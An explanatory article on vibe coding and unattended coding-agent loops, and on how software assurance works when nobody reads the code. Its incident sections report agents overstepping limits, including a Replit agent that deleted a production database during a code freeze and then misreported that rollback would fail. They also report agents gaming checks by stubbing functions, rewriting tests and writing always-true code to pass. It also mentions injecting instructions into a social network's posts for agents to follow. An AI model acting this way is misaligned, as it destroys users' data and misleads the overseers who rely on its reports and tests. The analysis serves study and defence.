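# Vibe coding and self-modifying coding loops: software assurance when nobody reads the code

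## What is vibe coding, and what did reading the code provide?

Vibe coding is building software by telling a large language model what a program should do, running the result, and asking for changes until it seems to work, without reading the code. A large language model is a system that has learned from vast quantities of text, including computer code, to produce more of it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of Tesla's Autopilot programme, coined the name in a post on X on 2 February 2025. The post received about 4.5 million views, according to *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research so far. Collins English Dictionary made the phrase its word of the year for 2025.

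Karpathy was describing his own habits. He spoke his requests aloud to a code editor with a model built in, accepted every change it offered, and wrote that "I don't read the diffs anymore". When the program failed, he pasted the error message back to the model without comment, and that usually fixed it. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The code soon grew beyond what he could follow without studying it. He called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", a limit that much of the later discussion left out.

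The following month, in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) defined vibe coding as "building software with an LLM without reviewing the code it writes". He argued that if a developer has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and could explain it to someone else, that is ordinary software development, even though a model wrote the code. Many writers have since adopted this distinction. Willison liked vibe coding and had published more than 80 experiments built that way, but he advised keeping it to low-stakes projects and taking particular care with passwords, private data and anything that could run up a bill.

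### The basic terms

Code is text in a programming language, which a computer carries out as instructions. A large program may run to thousands of files, so programmers seldom read one from end to end. They read changes. The list of lines that a change adds and removes is a diff, and here is one for the appointments page of an imaginary clinic:

```
- show(appointment)
+ if appointment.patient == current_user:
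+     show(appointment)
```

The minus sign marks the line that the change removes, and the plus signs mark the lines it adds. The site used to show any appointment to anyone who asked for it, and with this change it shows an appointment only to the patient whose appointment it is. In most teams, the author submits a diff as a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code, and a colleague reads it and either approves it or sends it back.

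A test is a small program that runs part of the main program and checks the output. For the clinic, a test could log in as one patient, request another patient's appointment, and report a failure if the page appears. Every test depends on a test oracle, which is whatever determines whether an output is correct. Here the oracle is the rule that patients may see only their own appointments. That rule is part of the specification, the statement of what the software must and must never do.

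A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and act on the results. *What is agentic engineering?* (Willison) explains that a program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, runs the tools the model calls, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the goal is met. Programmers call this program the harness. According to *A complete Agentic Engineering glossary* (Ricciuti, 2026), the harness also handles standing instructions, permissions, retries and the rules for when to stop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came out about three weeks after Karpathy's post. Karpathy had been copying error messages to the model by hand, which an agent does itself.

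### How the meaning widened

Willison was already complaining in March 2025 that people applied "vibe coding" to any code written with AI help. The academic literature stretched the term too. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) starts with a definition close to Karpathy's, in which developers judge code by watching what it does instead of reading it line by line. It then counts planning-driven and test-driven development as forms of vibe coding, though both involve a good deal of conventional engineering discipline. By February 2026, Addy Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, was calling it a "suitcase term" that covered everything from a weekend hack to a supervised professional workflow.

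Several people suggested names for the supervised kind. Willison (2025), in *Vibe engineering*, offered that phrase in October, half in jest. In the first week of February 2026, Karpathy proposed "agentic engineering", which has largely stuck, although Martin Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, prefers "agentic programming" for much the same thing. Karpathy reasoned that models in early 2025 had been good enough only for throwaway projects and demonstrations, whereas professionals now used agents by default. He said the aim was to gain from agents "without any compromise on the quality of the software" (Observer, *‘Vibe Coding’ Inventor Andrej Karpathy Has a New Term for A.I. Engineering*, 2026).

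The name is more settled than what the supervision involves. Karpathy wrote that engineers now direct agents and are "acting as oversight" (quoted in The Hans India's *Karpathy Says “Vibe Coding” Is Fading*), but a person can oversee work without reading it. Osmani set a stricter standard, in which engineers write a plan before prompting, review the agent's code as rigorously as a colleague's pull request, test relentlessly, and keep out any module they cannot explain.

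Three months later, Willison (2026), who had helped draw the distinction, reported in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* that he no longer kept to it. As agents became more reliable, he had stopped reviewing every line they produced, even for production software (software that real users depend on). He still applied decades of professional experience to the work, and he was uneasy about reviewing less. The name a developer gives to the method is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone has read the code. The names also change quickly. *Nobody Remembers the Last Future* (Stetskov, 2026) traces "loop engineering" from an interview in early June 2026 to paid online courses by August.

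### Degrees of human involvement

It is more useful to ask what the person still does. The arrangements in use run roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | What the model does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Suggests the next few words or lines | Writes the program and accepts or rejects each suggestion |
| Reviewed agent work | Writes and tests whole changes | Reads each diff before merging it |
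| Unread work | Writes whole changes on request | Runs the program and judges what it does |
| Unattended loop | Writes, runs and revises code through many cycles without a new prompt | Sets the goal and the stopping rule, then looks at the outcome |
| Self-modifying loop | Also changes its own tools, harness or standing instructions | Sets the starting conditions and the limits |

*The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) summarises a similar scale by Dan Shapiro, modelled on the levels of driving automation. The lowest level is "spicy autocomplete". In the middle, the developer reviews AI code full-time, and at the next level manages a team of agents. The highest level is the "dark factory", a process that turns specifications into software with nobody looking inside. At least one company, StrongDM, which sells access-control software, says it works this way. *Software Factories And The Agentic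 Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out two rules for the company's AI team: humans must not write code, and they must not review it.

A scale like this conflates how long the model works without a person with whether a person reads its output. The two can vary independently. An agent may work unattended all night and leave a diff that an engineer reads closely in the morning, while Karpathy was at his desk the whole time but read none of the code.

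Most of the published figures reflect the same confusion, because they measure who wrote the code rather than whether anyone read it, which is what matters for software assurance. Michels and colleagues report that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers. They also report that Stripe, the payments company, merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week containing no human-written code, and that a survey by the software vendor CloudBees put the average share of company code that AI had generated or assisted at 61%. Google's figure comes closest to measuring whether code was read, because it includes engineers' approval, but an engineer can approve a change after only a glance.

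### What reading the code contributed

Software assurance is justified confidence that a program does what it should and is free of serious flaws. To justify that confidence to a hospital or a regulator, an engineer needs reasons that other people can inspect, which takes more than a week of running without trouble. In safety-critical industries, engineers set out those reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it.

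For the clinic's website a very small one might look like this:

- **Claim:** No patient can see another patient's appointments.
- **Argument:** The check in the diff above compares the person asking with the patient on record and refuses if they differ. The claim therefore holds if the check works and if no page on the site gets around it.
- **Evidence:** A test logs in as one patient, asks for another's appointment and receives a refusal. A named reviewer has read the code behind every page that displays appointments and has found the check in each.

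Without the reviewer, the test still supports the first half of the argument, that the check works where someone tried it. Nothing supports the second half, because a test of one page cannot show that a forgotten export page has the same protection. Other evidence might fill the gap, such as an automatically generated list of every page that touches the appointments, but someone has to notice the gap and find that evidence.

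The most familiar reason to read code is to find defects, particularly those that never appear on the screen. Suppose a receptionist at the clinic tries to open a patient's appointment and gets a "permission denied" message. The site's owner pastes the message into a coding agent, and the agent deletes the permission check. The error goes away, so the problem looks fixed to anyone using the page, but every patient can now open every appointment in the clinic. The diff shows the deleted line with a minus sign in front of it, and a reader who knew what the line was for would question its removal.

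That reader looks for mistakes in the code and also compares the change with what somebody wanted, and much of what people want never gets into a prompt or a specification. The owner asked for an error to go away, but a colleague reading the change would have known that the owner wanted to keep the privacy rule. Fowler describes a related hazard, in which a model asked to enhance one part of a program introduces errors in parts that should not have changed. A diff lists every changed line, including those nobody asked to change, whereas a person trying out the new feature will probably look only at that feature.

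Reading also spreads knowledge of the system. Once a pull request has been reviewed, at least two people know how the access check works and why it is there, and either can repair it when it breaks. According to Osmani, projects without that knowledge demo well, but whoever then tries to modify, scale or secure them discovers that nobody understands the code. In 2025, Willison's rule for his own production work was not to commit code he couldn't explain to somebody else, which guards against this problem.

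Finally, reading the code supports accountability. When a reviewer approves a pull request, the record shows their name, and having read the code gives them grounds for the approval. Discussing StrongDM's method, Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) observes that existing legal frameworks assume that someone looked at the work. An engineer can still sign off on code that nobody has read, but the approval then needs other grounds, which the engineer should be able to state.

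### What reading never guaranteed

Unread code should be compared with code review as it actually happens, in which reviewers get tired and miss things. In a further post, Willison (2026) argues that looking over every line was never the most effective way to validate a change. Specialists have studied the code of OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on, for more than two decades. Yet in January 2026 its maintainers patched twelve previously unknown vulnerabilities, all found by an AI system, as Michels and colleagues report.

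Developers also don't read most of the code they depend on. An ordinary application uses many libraries, which are code that other people publish for reuse, to handle things like encryption, dates and images. It also runs on an operating system that its developers haven't read. Willison says he has begun to treat coding agents the way he treated other teams at large organisations. If another team gave him a service for resizing images, he would read the documentation, resize a few images and get on with his work, and he would look at the code only if something went wrong.

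The comparison fairly shows that using unread code is not reckless in itself. But people who rely on an unread library have other reasons to trust it. Somebody wrote it and presumably understood it. An established library also has many other users, who find and report its bugs. Its maintainers have a reputation to lose, while Willison concedes that Claude Code has none and cannot take accountability for its work. He also worries about what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance, in which each shortcut that does no apparent harm makes the next one feel safer.

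Some of the old signs of quality have also lost their value. A long commit history, thorough documentation and a full set of tests used to suggest that somebody had taken care over a project, but Willison says he can now produce all three in half an hour. He can't tell by looking, even in his own projects, whether the result is as good as one that took months. He now most values evidence that somebody has used the software, for example every day for a couple of weeks. Unlike a mature library with years of use, a program that an agent wrote this morning has no such record. If nobody has read its code either, any confidence in it has to come from tests, tools or limits on the damage it can do.

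## How does a coding loop build software without a reader?

A coding loop relies on signals that a machine can produce, mainly error messages and failed tests, for most of what a human reader would otherwise do. The agent changes some code, runs it, and uses the result to decide on its next change. This works without anyone looking at the code, but the loop can only correct mistakes that trigger a signal.

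### The inner loop

Suppose the owner of the imaginary clinic asks a coding agent to let patients cancel appointments online. The harness passes the request to the model. The session starts with none of the clinic's code in the model's context, so the model first searches the files for words such as "cancel" and reads whatever looks relevant. Then it edits two files to add a Cancel button and the function it triggers, and runs the tests.

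The tests fail because the database has no column named `cancelled_at`. The harness adds the error message to the model's input, and the model's next edit adds the column. The tests now pass. The model writes that the feature is finished, and the session ends because it calls no more tools.

Ge and colleagues sort the feedback in such loops into four kinds: messages from the compiler (the program that translates source code into processor instructions), results of running the code, comments from people, and the model's criticism of its own work. An unattended loop has no comments from people. It relies mostly on the first two kinds, because a model that misinterprets a request may well repeat the mistake when it criticises its work.

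Stopping is the least reliable step. By default, a session ends when the model generates a message that the job is done, which may be false. A harness can impose a firmer rule, such as continuing while any test fails or stopping after a fixed number of cycles. Agents also stop early to ask a question or report progress, and on a long job someone then has to restart them.

### The Ralph loop

An outer loop does the restarting automatically. The best-known example comes from Geoffrey Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, which appeared in July 2025 and takes its name from the eager, naive boy in *The Simpsons*. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering* (2026) traces the later fashion for "loop engineering" back to it. In its purest form, Ralph is a single line of Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer, which feeds the same file of instructions to a coding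 agent again and again. Spelled out, with the inner loop inside it, it works like this:

```
while true:                                    # outer loop
    context = prompt + specification + plan    # new session, no memory
    repeat:                                    # inner loop
        action  = model(context)               # search, read, edit or run
        result  = harness.carry_out(action)
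        context = context + action + result
    until the model calls no more tools
    # only the files survive into the next pass
```

Each session starts with no memory of the one before, so the loop has to store its progress in files. Huntley keeps a folder of specifications, which the model writes after a long conversation with him about what he wants. `fix_plan.md` lists the remaining work, and `AGENT.md` records how to build and run the program. In the prompt, Huntley tells the agent to study the specifications and the plan, pick the most important item, check that it isn't already built, build it, run the tests for that part, update the plan and save the change.

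This loop has no stopping condition and would run forever if left alone, so Huntley watches the plan and decides when the software is finished. When the plan runs out of tasks or the agent goes off course, he deletes the plan and runs a different prompt that compares the code with the specifications and writes a new plan. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin with nearly 200,000 installs, instead intercepts a session's exit and feeds the prompt back in until the task is complete. Anthropic recommends it for well-defined projects with clear success criteria.

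Huntley used Ralph to build a new programming language called CURSED. He reports that some mornings he woke to code that didn't compile, and had to choose between discarding it and writing new prompts to rescue it. Agents wrote placeholders where he wanted working functions, which he attributes to training that rewards code for compiling. They also reimplemented existing code that a text search had failed to find. He expects the method, guided by a senior engineer, to get a new project about 90% of the way to completion, and says he would never use it on an existing codebase.

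### One feature over three passes

The clinic's new feature shows how this can go wrong while everything appears to work. The two-line specification lets patients cancel online, but not within 24 hours of the appointment. When patients cancel by phone, receptionists use an older function, `release_slot`, which also offers the free time to the next person on the waiting list.

| Pass | What the owner sees | What changes unseen |
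|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Cancel button that works | The search for "cancel" misses `release_slot`, so the agent writes a second function, which ignores the waiting list |
| 2 | The button disappears 24 hours before an appointment | The agent hides the button but adds no check to the function behind it, so a request sent directly to the site still cancels the appointment |
| 3 | No difference, except that the plan now lists "remove duplicate code" as done | The agent finds both functions, keeps the newer one and deletes `release_slot`, so nobody on the waiting list hears about free appointments any more |

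All the tests pass after every session. The waiting-list rule existed only in the code of `release_slot`, not in the specification or the tests. The session that deleted that function had no record of why the clinic needed it. Someone reading the third diff could have caught the deletion.

Huntley tries to limit this kind of loss by having the agent write, beside each test, why the test matters, since later sessions won't have the reasoning. This helps only with requirements that have a test. The specifications can also be wrong. One of them defined the same keyword for two opposing purposes, and the loop wasted a lot of time building to it in the month before he noticed. His prompt also lets the agent correct the specifications when it finds inconsistencies, so the standard for judging the code can change along with the code.

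### Why the sessions are short

Huntley acknowledges that starting afresh on each pass is wasteful, but he does it because he found that results got worse as the model's context window filled. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Huntley assumed a window of about 170,000 tokens for the models of 2025. Every file the agent reads and every error message it receives takes up some of that space, so his rule is one item per pass.

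He also has the main session delegate work to subagents, which are separate sessions that search or read and send back a summary. His prompt allows up to 500 subagents at a time for most work but only one for building and testing, because hundreds of simultaneous test runs would overwhelm the process.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes designing his tests around the same limit. Early in 2026 he had agents write a compiler for the C programming language from scratch. His tests print a few lines at most and send the details to a log file that an agent can search. By default they run on a sample of 1% or 10% of the cases, because agents left to themselves would spend hours running tests instead of making progress.

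### Running agents in parallel

Carlini ran 16 agents at once, each in its own container, a walled-off computing environment with a separate copy of the code. An agent claimed a task by putting a file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the tool that records and combines programmers' changes, forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' changes with its own and uploaded the result. Conflicts between changes were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

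However, Git reports a conflict only when changes overlap in the text. If one agent alters what a function does while another writes new code that relies on the old behaviour, the two changes may merge without a conflict. Only a test, or somebody who reads both changes, will reveal the problem.

The arrangement worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It failed on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because the kernel amounts to one enormous test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini worked around this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a test oracle. His harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to involve the random selection, so different agents could work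 on different bugs.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using agents to translate Bun, a widely used toolkit he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. About two minutes into the main run, one agent set aside unsaved work, another brought it back, and a further command wiped it. Sumner banned the git commands responsible and divided 64 agents among four copies of the code.

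Others have run more agents with less supervision. Michels and colleagues describe a developer, Steinberger, who kept about 100 agents working on a single codebase without reading the code or following individual tasks. They also report that three developers on the OpenClaw project ran up a bill of about $1.3 million in thirty days, using roughly 100 agents to review every pull request, bug report and saved change.

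### Three large projects

The projects of Sumner, Carlini and StrongDM, the access-control company whose rules forbid people to write or review code, are among the best documented.

| | Bun port | C compiler | StrongDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust | Write a compiler from scratch, about 100,000 lines of Rust | Build software that manages user permissions across connected services |
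| Time | 11 days | Two weeks | Ongoing since July 2025 |
| Cost of the models | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 | A suggested minimum of $1,000 a day per engineer |
| Tests at the start | 60,624 on one version of Linux | Existing compiler test suites, and GCC for comparison | None |
| What people did | One engineer supervised the loops and read a good deal of the code | One researcher wrote the tests and the harness | A team of three built and watched over the system that writes the code |

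All three accounts come from people with an interest in the result. Sumner and Carlini work for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the models they used. StrongDM's team promotes its method to other companies.

#### The Bun port

Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused a long series of crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, saved the answers as a guide, and tried it on three files before attempting all 1,448. He then ran about 50 workflows, each a loop over a list of jobs: files to translate, then compiler errors, then commands that crashed, then failing tests. The first full translation didn't work at all, and at one point the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which Sumner used as a list of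 jobs.

For each change, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the diff, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume that the change was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled and looked plausible but freed memory that a library was still using.

When the agents went wrong, Sumner changed the loop instead of repairing the code by hand. Agents told to get the code to compile began replacing troublesome functions with empty ones and writing long comments to justify workarounds. He instructed the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Before merging, he checked that the tests were actually running and read much of the Rust alongside the original Zig. But the change added just over a million lines, so he relied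 heavily on the tests and the reviewing agents.

Sumner's team has since found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning things that worked until the port broke them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the port placed a necessary operation inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the operation ran when developers tested the program but not when users ran it. In another, an agent set a limit to a temporary value, with a comment that a later phase would replace it. None did, and some real projects hit the limit.

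However, Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code since 17 June 2026, and he says hardly anyone noticed. But on 19 July, Willison found that Bun still offered it only as a preview.

#### The C compiler

Carlini's compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes. The remaining faults he lists include relying on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on PC processors and producing less efficient programs than GCC does with all its optimisations switched off.

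Outsiders soon found more problems. According to mindaslab's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), even "Hello World", the usual first program for beginners, failed to compile at first because the compiler couldn't find some standard files. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that the compiler handled rare features of the language but missed many errors that a C compiler must flag, such as two definitions of the same name in the same place. The post suggests this is because models learn from code that already compiles. Carlini's choice of targets may also have contributed, since Linux and the other projects he used are working programs, which a compiler can build even if it overlooks errors.

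The compiler researcher John Regehr looked for a more dangerous fault, in which the compiler accepts a correct program and silently produces the wrong instructions. He tested the compiler with randomly generated programs, and it needed 11 fixes before an overnight run of about 200,000 tests found no more of these faults. A second testing tool then found none in a similar number of tests. A development process built around large test suites had missed those 11 bugs, but the later test results suggest that the code was sound enough to repair.

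#### StrongDM's withheld scenarios

According to McCarthy, StrongDM's agents did not get far until the team added tests, and then the agents started taking shortcuts. A function that always returns "true" will pass a narrow test, and an agent that can edit the tests can rewrite them to match its code. The team responded by writing scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often storing them outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. A model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

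To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built imitations of the outside services its software depends on, including Slack and Okta, which manages company logins. Coding agents made these from the services' public documentation, aiming for full compatibility with the most popular software for connecting to each one (Willison, 2026, *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*). The documentation gives the imitations some basis beyond the agents' guesses. But if agents misread how Okta treats a suspended employee, the product and the imitation could share the mistake, and the scenario would pass. McCarthy gives no defect counts, so it is hard to judge how often this happens. Willison visited the team in October 2025 and was impressed, but he has doubts about the cost, which he puts at $20,000 a month for each engineer.

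### Why a port is easier than a new product

Sumner had a reliable way to check the agents' work before he started. The Zig program defined correct behaviour, including details nobody had written down, and a reviewer could compare each new file with the old one. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version as they had checked the Zig one, and none were skipped or deleted. To be finished, the port had to pass every test on six platforms. Anthropic says its developers moved ten code packages, including Bun, to new languages in one month.

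Carlini had no old code to translate, but he had existing test suites and GCC to compare against. Even so, he put most of his effort into tests and feedback, because agents given a faulty check will solve the wrong problem.

A clinic owner who asks for "a better booking system" has no older program to check the new one against and no set of tests. Someone has to write the specification and the tests, and if the coding agent writes both, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the tests. The loop will then run smoothly towards the wrong goal, as Huntley's did for a month. The vaguer the request, the more the owner has to judge the product by trying it, but the owner in the three passes above saw nothing wrong.

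Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI coding raises productivity on new code but that the gains shrink or reverse on mature codebases, though they note that no study has been designed to test this. The Bun port is only weak evidence against the conjecture, even though Bun was a mature program, because a port is supposed to preserve the program's behaviour, so almost any difference is a sign of a mistake. An agent adding a feature to a mature program has to change some behaviour and preserve the rest, and often nobody has written down which is which. Huntley's refusal to run Ralph on an existing codebase makes sense for that kind of work.

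## What has gone wrong in software that shipped unread?

News reports often group together vibe coding failures that have three different causes. Some came from flaws in code that nobody had read. In others, an agent had access to live data that it didn't need. The rest were ordinary mistakes in configuring or releasing software, which programmers were making long before language models. Each cause needs a different check. For example, reading every line of an application's code won't stop an agent from deleting the application's database.

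These incidents show what can happen, but they don't establish a failure rate, because nobody counts the unread programs that run without trouble. Failures that involve AI are also more likely to make the news than similar failures that don't.

### Lovable's open databases

Lovable is a Swedish service that builds web applications from plain-language descriptions. The applications run mostly in the visitor's browser and often store their data in Supabase, a hosted database service. The browser sends requests directly to the database with a key that anyone can find by inspecting the page. Supabase intends this key to be public. Protection is supposed to come from row-level security, a set of database rules that determine which rows each user may read or change.

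For the imaginary clinic, the rules for reading appointments could be this short:

```
alter table appointments enable row level security;
create policy own_appointments on appointments
    for select using (patient_id = auth.uid());
```

The first line closes the table to requests from browsers, and the other two let logged-in patients read their own rows. Without these lines the site looks and works the same, because the page requests only the current patient's appointments. But a visitor can edit that request to get every row in the table.

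In March 2025, Matt Palmer found this flaw in Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. By changing one request, he could read the email addresses of about 500 users. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) reports that he and a colleague then wrote a script to visit the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase and check for the same flaw. The script found inadequate rules on 170 of them, about 10%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to developers' accounts with other services. In April, an engineer at the data-analysis company Palantir independently found the flaw and posted examples that included home addresses and personal debts.

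The 10% figure covers one kind of flaw in one company's showcase projects during one month. The script checked only each site's homepage and never logged in, so it may have missed other exposed data on the same sites. Palmer did not compare these sites with hand-coded ones, and he worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable.

The flaw now has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of disclosed software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a copy of the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It also records that Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Customers can meet that responsibility only if they can tell when the protection is missing, and Palmer suspected that many of them didn't fully understand Supabase's row-level security settings.

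Reading the diffs might not have helped much, because the problem was missing lines, and a reviewer would have had to know that they should be there. It is more reliable to send the database a request without logging in and confirm that it refuses. Lovable added a security scanner in April 2025, but Palmer reports that it checked only whether a site had any rule, not whether the rule was right. When he tested Linkable again a month later, the rules seemed to work for logged-in users, but when he removed the login details from his request, he could read the data and even add a record marked as "paid".

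### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, wrote on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site. At the end of January 2026, as the site was going viral, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz browsed it as ordinary visitors and found its Supabase key within minutes. Row-level security was missing here too.

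Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the researchers could reach 1.5 million access tokens, about 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations between agents. The tokens would have let anyone post as any agent, and some of the conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts. The researchers could also edit any post. Since other agents read those posts, an intruder could have planted instructions for them to follow.

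Moltbook's team closed the holes in four rounds, finishing about three hours after Wiz first contacted them. The first round protected only some of the tables. After the second, the researchers found that strangers could still change posts, and after the third they found more exposed tables, one with over 29,000 email addresses. A list of every table, stating who may read it and who may change it, would have let the team fix all the holes at once, and would have been worth checking before launch.

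The Moltbook and Lovable cases are closer to failures of unread code than to ordinary configuration errors. Both involved what security specialists call broken access control, which lets users read or change things without permission. Wiz traced Moltbook's problem to "a single Supabase configuration setting", which a programmer working by hand can also forget. But rules about who may see what are part of what an application has to do, even when they are stored in the database. Schlicht and many of Lovable's customers relied on a model to supply those rules and did not check whether it had.

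### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with Replit's coding agent. He told the agent he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing is supposed to change, but it deleted the production database, which held the application's live data.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. The rollback did work, as Lemkin said in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Replit's own documentation, quoted by The Stack, listed database changes among the things a rollback restores. However, an entry in the public AI incident monitor kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), still refers to "permanent data loss".

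Lemkin also asked the agent to explain itself. According to Tom's Hardware, it said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the scale of the catastrophe 95 out of 100. This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation when asked for one, and the same agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

The agent was able to delete the data because it had access to the production database while doing development work. The instruction to leave things alone didn't remove its ability to change them. Reading the application's code couldn't have prevented the deletion, because the damage came from a command that the agent ran. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the deletion "should never be possible". Replit began separating development databases from production ones, which would probably have been enough to save Lemkin's data. It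 also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a founder posting as lifeof_jer reported that an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single command to the hosting provider. The account is unverified. Backups that the agent had no permission to delete would have limited the loss.

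Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a disputed incident of this kind in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool, had caused two outages. The Stack quotes a senior employee who told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denied that the second outage had happened. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes a post in which Amazon said the first had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and blamed "misconfigured access controls", not AI. Both explanations of the first outage can be true, because misconfigured access controls can give an agent too much power. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems.

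### Amazon's retail outages

The argument over Amazon grew in March 2026, when its retail website had four serious incidents in one week. During the longest, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon attributed that outage to an erroneous code deployment.

Amazon then held a meeting of engineers to discuss the failures. *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by Ars Technica, quotes a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" and mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note also listed as a contributing factor new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of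 the note, and that somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

Amazon replied publicly that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code and only one had involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have.

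The note and Amazon's reply could both be accurate, though the coverage made them seem harder to reconcile and outsiders can't tell. The note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while the reply covered outages within about a week. An "AI-assisted change" could also include code that an engineer typed by hand on a model's advice, which is not "AI-written code". Amazon has said it has no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company has released no data that would let anyone check.

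Amazon's response is also in dispute. Several outlets reported that AI-assisted changes would now need a senior engineer's approval, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need it. However, Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

No public account shows whether anyone had read the code behind these outages, so they are weak evidence about unread code. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in its monitor, attributes them to "inadequate review of AI-generated code", but the entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. If Amazon's account is right, the useful checks would have been removing the old wiki page and releasing the change to a small part of the site first.

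### The Claude Code leak

Also in March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code through an error in packaging, the step that gathers the files users will download. This kind of error can happen when the program is sound and engineers have read all of its code, so the leak is an ordinary release error, even though the product is a coding agent. Automatically checking the package's contents against a list of permitted files would probably have caught it.

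### The rsync dispute

Rsync is a free tool that administrators have used for decades to copy and back up files. Version 3.4.3, released on 20 May 2026, fixed six security vulnerabilities, but some users soon found that their backups no longer worked. They noticed that many of the recent changes listed Claude, Anthropic's model, as a co-author. An angry complaint on the project's page drew more than 300 comments, including violent drawings aimed at the maintainer, Andrew Tridgell.

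Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code* reports Tridgell's reply. He admitted that the release had broken some valid but uncommon uses that neither the project's tests nor his manual testing had covered. He said he had put security first because maintainers were receiving a flood of vulnerability reports, many of them AI-generated. He had used Claude on a new set of tests, and models from OpenAI and Google to cross-check it, but he had designed the tests himself and "reviewed every part". By that account, the work on the tests was not vibe coding.

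Unusually for such complaints, the claim that Claude made rsync worse can be checked against the project's history. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* (2026) counts reported bugs per ten commits (saved changes) for each release. Version 3.4.3, in which Claude contributed to 28 of the 34 commits, scored 6.76. That is worse than about three-quarters of the 35 releases made without Claude, though nine of those were worse still. The previous version, with Claude in 9 of 50 commits, scored 0.80. The analysis concludes that the two releases look normal and that the data suggest Claude did no harm.

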